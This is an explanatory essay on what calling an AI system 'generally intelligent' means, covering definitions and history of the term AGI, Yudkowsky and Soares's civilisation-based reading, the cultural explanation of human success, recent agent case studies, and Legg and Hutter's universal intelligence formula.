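# What is meant by calling an AI system generally intelligent?

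## What "general" and "intelligence" refer to, and three readings of the phrase

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that is generally intelligent, meaning that it can deal with a wide range of problems, as people do. Most earlier AI programs dealt with a single kind of problem. For years, the term was used mainly by a small group of researchers to describe a distant goal. The arrival of chatbots, which people can talk to in ordinary language, raised the question of whether ChatGPT, the best known of them, is already generally intelligent.

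Informed people disagree about whether current AI systems are generally intelligent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks they are. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told George Musser for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). He argues that a program has to learn a lot about the world to predict the next word of a text, and that there is then no fixed limit to what one can ask of it. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness disagrees in the same article. He thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the entire internet first or spend vast computing power on an easy question. It would have read far less than a person has and would reason better. Agüera y Arcas judges a system by what it can do, while Bach also considers the data and computing power it needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn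 in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, write in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), on the book's website, that the answer "could be either yes or no", depending on what the asker means.

The name ChatGPT now also refers to a different kind of system. In 2023 a chatbot was little more than a large language model with a text box. (A large language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict text, and then to answer, reason and act.) A chatbot of late 2026 is a language model with tools, such as a browser or a code editor, and some memory of earlier conversations. It often works as an agent, carrying out many steps by itself. The software that passes the model inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions is called a harness. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and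 colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind recommend judging the whole system, since companies often don't disclose its inner workings and people don't use the bare model. They acknowledge that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The harness can make a large difference. On a benchmark that puts agents in unfamiliar environments without instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

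### Breadth and level

"General" refers to the range of tasks a system can do or learn to do. This is separate from its level, which is how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, because it beats every human at arithmetic and can do nothing else. Musser, by contrast, describes the first large language models as barely articulate, yet general.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) turns the two dimensions into a grid and places the AI systems of the time in it.

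| Level | Yardstick | Narrow systems | General systems, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | an unskilled human, or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | none |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly (spelling and grammar) | none |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none |
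| Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | none |

Morris and colleagues put the calculator at "Level 0", the level for things that are not AI, so they had decided what counts as AI before they graded anything.

The grid makes breadth and level look more separate than they are in practice. Morris and colleagues define breadth as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen threshold of performance, so breadth can't be measured until someone picks the threshold. By the standard of an unskilled human, the ChatGPT of 2023 was very broad, but in their judgement it matched the median skilled adult at little beyond short essays and simple code. They disagreed on this point with Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who had declared that year that AGI was already here. Both sides thought breadth essential, but Morris and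 colleagues replied that a model that can do mathematics only unreliably does not yet have the breadth that matters.

A narrow program is one that people must reprogram or reconfigure when its circumstances change a little. Breadth has no natural upper limit. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), no system with realistic resources is likely to be arbitrarily general, and it would be a strange coincidence if humans were as general as a system can be. Some authors see the limits of human generality as a problem for the whole idea. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), for example, finds a contradiction in calling human cognition "general" in a limited sense. That objection applies only if "general" means "unlimited", and hardly anyone in this debate uses the word that way.

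"Intelligence" is the harder word. Psychologists have some reason to treat it as one thing. Chollet (2019) recounts in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that Charles Spearman found correlations between people's results on seemingly unrelated mental tests and proposed a single factor, *g*, to explain them. A person's high score on one test is therefore some evidence of high scores on others. This inference isn't safe for AI systems, which tend to have a jagged profile, with some abilities far above human level and others far below it in the same system. A single word or number hides these differences. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that researchers should stop measuring intelligence, because the tests meant to capture it fail to predict how well language models answer questions, summarise or write code. They propose measuring breadth and reliability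 directly over many tasks instead, which would still require someone to choose the tasks.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud worried about what would happen once weapons production no longer depended on people, who get tired, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars". He used the term for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can serve in nearly any phase of industry or war that would otherwise need a human mind. Morris and colleagues say this definition emphasises inner processes as well as abilities, because it compares the systems with the brain. But Gubrud goes on to say that the systems need not copy the brain or be conscious,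 so long as they can replace human brains in jobs that range from managing a mine to planning a battle.

A few years later Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, came up with the same three words without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001. Ben Goertzel, for whom Legg had worked, puts it at "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011). Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI with broad abilities and needed a title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. "Strong AI" implied that a chess computer as good as Deep Blue was "weak AI", which was rude to its makers, and philosophers already used the term for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel liked the echo of *g* in Legg's suggestion but had doubts about all three words. He thought that no real intelligence would ever be totally general, and that nobody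 had a fully clear idea of what intelligence was.

Goertzel and Pennachin's book defined the term as a system with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. This definition does not mention humans, whereas Gubrud had in mind a substitute for human minds in factories and armies. A machine that ran every factory but learned little that was new to it would come close to Gubrud's meaning but would not meet Goertzel and Pennachin's definition.

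The term has since taken on more meanings. The overview *AGI*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists some that concern money more than ability, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% annual growth of the world economy. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean something far above human level, or are asking whether the machine is conscious. In the same article, Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

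### Three readings

Yudkowsky and Soares sort the meanings by how much the speaker is claiming. Someone who says that AIs are now generally intelligent might mean any of these:

1. AI has whatever combination of abilities produced human civilisation.
2. AI has come far enough that people argue heatedly over whether humans or AIs are smarter.
3. AI is so clearly smarter than any human, deeply and across the board, that the argument has stopped.

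They add a grim variant of the last, in which the argument has stopped because nobody is left to have it.

The reading about civilisation refers to a cause, something that humans have and chimpanzees lack. Nobody has pinned down what it is, so nobody can test a chatbot for it directly. In the summer of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares called it a reasonable guess that OpenAI's GPT-5 was still less general at reasoning than a human child. They thought it plausible that the model had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns, while a child uses fewer, deeper ones. They also allowed that a little more scale, one new algorithm or four new algorithms might close the gap.

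Whether people are arguing is much easier to check, because it is a fact about people. They were arguing by 2025, and Yudkowsky and Soares remark that nobody had to have that conversation ten years earlier. The argument was still going in September 2026, when Bach and Agüera y Arcas gave Musser opposite answers. But human argument is a crude measure, because people can keep disputing out of pride or stop because they have lost interest, without any change in the machines. The two readings do capture a gradual transition with a beginning and an end. Yudkowsky and Soares use chess as their example. Programs did not reach human level on any particular day, but they had reached it by the time they could easily beat the world champion.

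Yudkowsky and Soares mostly avoid the term AGI for this reason. They say their argument about danger does not depend on whether ChatGPT is "really" a general intelligence.

### The choices every definition makes

Testing for general intelligence requires further choices, starting with which humans to compare the system with. Morris and colleagues compare each skill with adults who have that skill, so they would measure a system's English only against that of fluent, literate people. Burnell and colleagues prefer a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. These standards can differ widely. The median adult knows almost nothing about contract law, and a system at that level would be no use to a law firm. Yudkowsky and Soares define "superhuman AI" by comparison with the most competent individuals, and reserve "superintelligence" for AI with which even groups of people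 cannot compete in any practically important domain. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level" is a "sociological comparison" and cannot ground a theory, because there is no agreed set of tasks or way of adding up abilities. This is a fair point about theory, but it is too strong when applied to measurement, since researchers can name a sample and a list of tasks and report results against them, provided they don't present those choices as the only ones possible.

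Another decision is whether to grade what a system can do or what it can learn to do. Performance is easier to test, but it is also easier to inflate, because a developer can train a system on the tasks in the test. Intelligence tests for people avoid this problem by using questions the test-takers have not practised, and Chollet wants tests for machines to do the same. But it can be unclear whether a system has learned something. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) raises the case of a chatbot that picks up a task from examples in the user's message, which leaves its underlying network unchanged. A model with broad enough training might also seem to learn a task quickly when it has already met something similar.

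Older definitions often included physical work. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recounts the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction of machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. The "coffee test", which people usually credit to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Morris and colleagues count physical skill as extra breadth but do not require it, and METR's definition covers only non-physical work at an expert level. Science News, in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025), explains that robotics fell behind the rest of computing, and most of the field narrowed its definition to tasks a person can do at a computer, then to the economically valuable ones. Because this narrowing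 favours what machines already do well, they will meet the definition sooner, whether or not they improve.

Last comes the question of how to treat a jagged profile: by its average or by its weakest point. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, worked this through on ten scores that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 for abilities such as mathematics, vision and memory. The tool is the generalised mean of the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$,

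$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and high scores make up for low ones. As $p$ falls, low scores weigh more. At $p = 0$, taken as a limit, it becomes the geometric mean (multiply the scores together and take the $n$th root), and as $p$ goes to minus infinity only the lowest score counts. GPT-5's ordinary average was 58% and its geometric mean was 16%. Fourati's preferred figure, which averages $M_p$ over all $p$ from −1 to 1, was 24%. GPT-5's lowest score, for storing long-term memories, was zero.

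The 16% is unreliable because it depends heavily on how Fourati handles a score of zero. The geometric mean of any set of numbers that includes zero is zero, and Fourati gets a positive figure by replacing the zero with one millionth. Using a value a thousand times higher would have doubled the result. The reasoning behind the stricter measures is sounder. In people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory, so a severe deficit in one ability impairs the rest. Burnell and colleagues likewise expect a system that is weak in even one of their ten faculties to fail at some tasks most people can do. It is less certain that a deficit does as much damage in a machine, since a harness that stores notes can partly replace a memory the model lacks.

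*Unsocial Intelligence*, a taxonomy of AGI definitions by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), argues that none of these decisions is purely technical. It describes intelligence as what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and approves of something, as "health" does. Deciding which abilities count as intelligence therefore also involves ranking abilities by worth. Leaving out physical tasks ranks mental work above manual work. Measuring by economic value, as OpenAI does when it defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, treats other work as worth less. The paper's clearest example is Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that language models had achieved "the most important parts" of AGI, which they made while conceding that the models were poor at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. That claim rests on a value judgment, because no experiment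 could establish that translation matters more than arithmetic.

The taxonomy covers further choices that most people defining intelligence overlook, including whether it belongs only to individuals or also to groups, such as a firm or a scientific community, and whether it includes judging which goals are worth pursuing. Most definitions in AI count only skill at reaching goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues extend their criticism even to the levels of Morris and colleagues, which look like a neutral common language for comparing models, assessing risks and tracking progress. The vocabulary best suited to one of those purposes may suit another badly. For example, a regulator who fears that a system could help to make a weapon cares about its strongest abilities, while an employer who wants it to handle the accounts unsupervised cares about its weakest.

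Once someone has chosen the comparison group, the tasks and the way of combining scores, whether a given chatbot passes as AGI is a question of fact rather than taste. Some of these choices also depend partly on unsettled facts, such as whether a machine needs a body to acquire certain kinds of knowledge. But the person claiming that a system is AGI often makes the choices too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a performance is only as general as the set of tasks behind it, and that the claimant picks the set. Sometimes claimants leave their choices unstated. The AGI Society noted that when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, greeted GPT-6 Astra as the arrival of AGI in September 2026, neither named a definition or a test.

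## Yudkowsky and Soares: the abilities that let humans build a civilisation

When Yudkowsky and Soares speak of the abilities behind civilisation, they mean whatever lets humans, unlike chimpanzees, build rockets, centrifuges and cities. An AI system is generally intelligent in this sense if it has the same abilities, or different ones that achieve the same results. Doctors similarly spoke of "the cause of cholera" before they knew of the bacterium, when they still argued about whether the cause was in the air or the water.

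Yudkowsky and Soares are deliberately vague because they want their argument about the danger of AI to hold whatever scientists later learn about how minds work, so they point to an effect that nobody disputes. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on their book's website, they count seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry for humans over thirty years and none for chimpanzees. They add in *Is "human-level intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, also on the website, that chimpanzees don't write even mediocre science papers, because they don't write at all. They also imagine aliens whose technology is about as advanced as ours, but who swim better than humans and walk worse, or play better poker and do worse mathematics. It would be hard to say, ability by ability, whether such aliens were "human-level", but they would still be on our side of whatever line separates us from chimpanzees.

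### From spears to rockets

The argument that such an ability exists starts from the brain. The human brain is much like a chimpanzee's in design but three to four times larger. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that our ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. Yet humans now fly faster than a falcon and dive deeper than a sperm whale, in metal craft they designed. Natural selection can't have put metallurgy into the genes of people who had no metal, so humans must have learned it. The ability that lets them learn it therefore extends far beyond the tasks it evolved for.

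The point about selection is the firmest part of this argument. Beavers are born to build dams and bees to build hives, but a human engineer can learn to build both without being born to do either. It is less clear what in the brain makes the difference. *The Emergence of Intelligence*, an essay in Scientific American, compares the size of the cortex, the part of the brain most involved in making new associations. Flattened out, a human's would cover four sheets of typing paper, a chimpanzee's one sheet and a rat's a postage stamp. But the essay questions whether having more of what other animals have is the whole explanation, and attributes most of the difference to a specialisation such as the one for language.

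Yudkowsky and Soares also think the change was abrupt. They write that, to the naked eye, it looks as if "some kind of dam broke", and they point out that nobody has found evidence of *Homo erectus* making poor attempts to build nuclear reactors two million years ago. But a sudden jump in what a species produces does not have to come from a sudden jump in how clever its members are.

An AI could have general intelligence in this sense without performing at human level. Evolution gave humans separate abilities for walking, throwing stones and outwitting one another, in addition to whatever makes them general. An AI without those abilities could be less capable than a person overall and still be able to learn almost any subject, including ones its designers had never thought of. Conversely, a program could beat people at thousands of tasks because it had been prepared separately for each, yet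 lack this general ability to learn. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore include the ability in their definition of superhuman AI, alongside outperforming the best humans.

Nor does generality mean being able to solve everything. Humans can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs do. Yudkowsky and Soares treat generality as a matter of degree. The chess computer Deep Blue could not even play checkers. A variant of the first algorithm to master Go also broke records at chess and did very well at Atari video games, though it could not fetch milk from the store. This view is a little hard to reconcile with the dam, which suggests a threshold. Generality could increase gradually and still cross a threshold, as water warms slowly and then boils, but nobody can say where that threshold is. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no mature theory of generality and that they can't turn their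 description into a formal definition. In practice, they advise judging a system by how much it learns rather than how much it knows.

People often extend the comparison and say that AI will be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls this a deceptive analogy and cites Ramez Naam, who argues that future technologies will still obey the laws of physics and that people can describe them with tools such as economics and game theory. Chimpanzees have no such tools for describing a city. This is a good objection to the idea that advanced AI must be incomprehensible to us, but a weaker argument that we could compete with it.

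### The rival explanation: culture

Perhaps individual humans are not very clever. The cognitive neuroscientist Chris Summerfield, quoted in the Pagosa Daily Post's *How Smart Am I, Really?*, bets that if a person and a chimpanzee were stranded on a desert island, the chimpanzee would survive longer.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes this case at length in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Henrich argues that humans do so well because they copy one another accurately enough for know-how to build up over generations, far beyond what one person could work out. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which crossed Australia in 1860–61 and ran out of food on the way back. The explorers had ordinary human brains, but they did not know how the local Aboriginal people made a fern called nardoo safe to eat. Burke and Wills ate plenty of it and still died. Their companion John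 King survived because the Yandruwandha people took him in.

The dates also favour culture. According to Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, but behaviourally modern humans, with symbolic thought and complex tools, appear in the archaeological record only around 77,000 years ago. Cities are only several thousand years old. If people had brains good enough for rocketry through most of that time, they must have lacked something else. (They may not have had such brains at first, since fossil skulls show the size of a brain better than its wiring.)

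A toy model shows how accumulation could produce a jump. Suppose that each generation invents an amount $a$ of know-how, and that a fraction $r$ of everything it knows reaches the next generation. The stock of know-how then levels off at

$$K = \frac{a}{1-r}.$$

If half of the stock passes to the next generation ($r = 0.5$), it never exceeds two generations' worth of invention. If 99% passes on, it grows to a hundred generations' worth, although nobody has become more inventive. To an outside observer, this would also look like a sudden breakthrough.

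Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested the cultural explanation in a 2007 paper in *Science*. They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze, working out what a person was trying to do or learning a solution by watching. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better at both kinds. On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children got 74%, and the two ape species between 33% and 36%. In one social task, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube containing a reward. The children copied the method, while the apes tended to try to break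 the tube or get the reward out with their teeth.

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, which give them access to everything their group knows. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that human brains are better at everything from the start, but weaker evidence about adults, because a two-year-old's brain has years of growth ahead of it and many of the chimpanzees were much older. The comparison was also not quite even. The primatologist Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in 2008 that the children were dealing with members of their own species and the apes were not.

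Research on other animals supports both sides to some extent. *The evolution of general intelligence*, a scholarly review, finds the evidence consistent with some general intelligence in rodents and primates. In that case, humans would differ in having more of it, or in what they do with it. The review also supports a cultural account, in which young animals build their survival skills largely from what they learn from others. But it warns that a common factor in animals' test scores is not yet proof of general intelligence.

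The reply to the cultural explanation is that culture needs minds that can absorb and extend it. In the twentieth century, psychologists raised several chimpanzees in human homes, surrounded by human culture. Some chimpanzees in language experiments learned dozens of signs, but none came close to learning what a child learns. In the toy model, $r$ depends partly on the learners' brains, and so does $a$, because somebody had to notice each improvement, even if it was small and partly luck. Henrich himself argues that natural selection came to favour brains that were good at learning from others, so culture and individual ability are not strict alternatives. The remaining disagreement is over how far one mind could get with everything its predecessors wrote down but nobody to work with.

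### One mind or a population

If the ability belongs to a single mind, a tester could measure how well one agent learns a subject it has never met. An agent that passed would be powerful, and a thousand copies would be more so. If the ability belongs to a population, testing one agent could miss it, just as judging humanity by Burke and Wills would. The tester would have to give a team of agents a long project and check whether the later ones built on what the earlier ones had found. A mediocre model with good shared notes might then do better than a brilliant one that forgot everything, and the harness would be part of the intelligence. Summerfield's worry about what will happen when AI systems begin to interact with each other fits this second view.

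Teams of agents differ from human groups in ways that could help or hurt. Agents can copy a file without losing anything, so $r$ is close to one for whatever they write down. But a thousand copies of one model share the same blind spots and lack the variety of experience that a thousand people would have.

Chatbots also provide a test of the cultural explanation, because they have taken in more of the written record than any person could. If written culture were all that mattered, the chatbots of 2025 should have been far ahead of every human, and they weren't. This suggests that having the stock of knowledge is different from being able to add to it. The test is imperfect, because people leave much of what they know unwritten. The explorers, for example, had no written instructions for preparing nardoo.

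### The verdict on GPT-5

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that GPT-5 was less general at reasoning than a child, which amounts to a tentative no on whether it was generally intelligent in their sense. If they had to compare the two, they wrote, ChatGPT struck them as less intelligent than a human "in some deep sense", and its poor memory for past events was only part of the reason. They had no test to support this, and conceded that a child would do worse than the model on some comparable tasks. If their guess was right, it applies even more to the chatbots of 2023, which could do less.

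Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea on their page on general intelligence with Alice and Beth, who have each moved to a new town. Alice memorises one route to the hardware store, another to the grocery store and a third to the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on the routes she knows, but Beth will do better everywhere else. Beth can also find a way around rush-hour traffic, or even lay out the streets of another town. They guess that GPT-5 was more like Alice, but with an enormous number of memorised routes.

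This makes the guess hard to check. If Alice memorises enough routes, hardly any destination is new to her, and an observer will struggle to tell her from Beth. Developers keep training models on more kinds of task, so testers keep running out of unfamiliar tasks.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that GPT-5 may have lacked only scale, just as a human brain is roughly a chimpanzee brain made three to four times larger. Or it may have lacked some important component and relied instead on huge amounts of practice and memorisation. A "brilliant (and also incredibly stupid)" invention might supply that component. An AI that had it might learn from experience about as efficiently as a person, which is what Chollet's tests are meant to measure, and could still memorise the whole internet.

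If scale is all that is missing, larger models should get steadily better at tasks unlike any in their training. If a component is missing, they should keep improving at whatever developers can give them practice in, but stay poor at everything else until someone invents that component. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, but that fits either explanation, because computers can check proofs, which lets developers give a model almost unlimited practice.

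### What agents have done with little direction

What agents do when left alone for a long time is more telling. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents, running its model Claude Mythos 5, had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. They were told to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) describes the search in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. After these instructions, the agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions. For each task, one agent planned and did the work and a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. They collected about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for humans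 to read.

An agent made the discovery during a side investigation. It was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the pattern, it counted the repeats and checked known systems and published papers for anything similar. The system, which Anthropic calls ART, consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. Nobody yet knows what ART does, but its repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

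That side path is the best evidence of generality in the episode. In the Anthropic team's paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that ordinary software for such searches sorts what it finds by features chosen beforehand. It misses any oddity that doesn't fit them, so even systematic surveys end with a human expert looking through the results. Here an agent did some of that checking and noticed something nobody had told it to look for.

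But Yoon and colleagues also trace the agent's behaviour to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA, so the model could already recognise repeats when the search began. The team's work includes training Claude in biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The argument from chimpanzees depends on humans having mastered rocketry even though nothing in their evolution prepared them for it. A closer parallel would be a team of agents that mastered a science missing from their training.

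It is disputed how much humans directed the work and who deserves credit for it. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, had worked on the enzyme system for four years, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026). He had kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account, and told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on much more human direction and earlier knowledge than the word "autonomous" implies. Anthropic denies that its team learned from Mestre's conversations, according to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push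 Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

Being first matters much less for judging intelligence than for assigning credit, because an agent that finds by itself what a biologist has already found shows the same ability as if it had been first. But if the model had somehow absorbed Mestre's results, the agent would have been remembering the answer, as Alice remembers a route. Mestre's work is unpublished, so outsiders can't yet compare it with the agent's.

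Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". A widely shared post, which Newsroom America relays from MIT Technology Review, argued that spotting a strange cluster of genes is often easy, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said that such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them, and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Recul reports that Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed, because an agent given a broad instruction used its own judgement about what mattered in the data. Sudre's description is fair, but the agent was exercising judgement within a field the model already knew. The search also lasted less than a day, which is too short to show whether a population of agents can build up knowledge as human populations do.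 The search is therefore better evidence of general intelligence in the agents of late 2026 than anyone could offer for GPT-5, but it does not show that they are generally intelligent in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense.

A second Anthropic project shows the human contribution more clearly. Claude models designed binders, which are small proteins that bind tightly to a target, as many drugs do. The models chose where on each target to bind and ran existing design software by themselves, in one mode for 48 hours, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. They also had a protocol of roughly 16,000 words, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. That protocol is accumulated culture that people had written down, and the models could absorb and use it, which no chimpanzee could do.

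Project Vend tested an agent in business for months rather than hours, though with the weaker models of 2025. That spring, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put a Claude agent, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over chat, while people did the physical work. In the first month or so it lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts. By the end of the year the business had expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped losing money. Staff could still talk the agent into bad decisions. For example, it was ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed months ahead, until someone pointed out that American law bans trading in onion futures.

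People made most of the changes that improved the shop. They replaced the model with newer ones, gave Claudius better tools and made it follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. Claudius learned little from experience. Early in the trial, an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end the discounts, but was offering them again within days.

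## Legg and Hutter: a formula for intelligence that does not mention humans

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't turn generality into a formal definition. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had attempted one long before, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected about 70 definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers (the count comes from Legg and Veness, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, 2011) and looked for what these had in common. Most described an individual who faces a situation they don't fully know in advance and learns enough about it to succeed at something. Legg and Hutter concluded that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

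Legg and Hutter left humans out on purpose because they wanted a scale that could measure anything from a fly to a machine far more intelligent than any person. They also objected to the Turing test because it rewards resemblance to humans. A machine passes if judges can't tell its typed conversation from a person's, so it could fail by doing arithmetic too quickly or never making a typing error. In one contest, the judges mistook a human for a machine, and one explained that no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

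### The formula

In this definition, an environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which someone repeatedly tosses two 50-cent coins. The player guesses the number of heads and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, another guess may be better, and an intelligent player will notice after a while and switch. The reward is only a number, so nobody has to explain the goal in words, and the agent learns which actions bring rewards, as a dog does with treats.

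The agent's score adds up its results over all environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
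- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

A string of a trillion zeros is long but has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A record of a thousand coin tosses is much shorter but almost certainly more complex, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. The same idea applies to environments, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits therefore counts about a thousand times as much as one with 20 bits.

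Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. When an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the correct answer is 10, although the expression $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and then 58 for k = 5. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Critics of the weighting have to propose a different one, because some unequal weighting is unavoidable.

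Under this measure, a crude agent that copes with many environments can score higher than an expert in one. The chess computer Deep Blue is superb in one fairly complex environment, which has a tiny weight, and gets little reward in others. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards, and usually repeats the action that has brought the most reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, scores highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with events so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank, but thought they might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain deals with signals from the human senses.

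The formula also ignores computing power, so a machine that looked up every answer in an impossibly large table would count as intelligent. Legg and Hutter defend this by arguing that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Bach, who faults chatbots for the data and computing power they need, would disagree. Chollet objects to all skill-based measures because developers can raise a system's skill just by training it more. But the formula does favor fast learning, since an agent that takes a long time to work out a game usually gets less reward from it.

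### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist gets the full reward in A and none in B or C, while a generalist gets a moderate reward in A and a high reward in B and C.

| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in C | Score if A is simplest | Score if C is simplest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
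| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

With A as the simplest environment, the generalist scores 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.5, the same as the specialist. If A and C swap complexities, the generalist scores much higher than the specialist, although neither agent has changed.

The tie is awkward for a measure of generality. The formula is a weighted sum, so like the ordinary average in Fourati's comparison, it lets high scores compensate for low ones. A has more weight than B and C together, so a perfect score in A makes up for zeros in both of the others. A geometric mean with the same relative weights would give the specialist 0 and the generalist about 0.54. But this doesn't work when the measure includes every computable environment, because one of them gives no reward whatever the agent does, which would make every agent's geometric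 mean zero.

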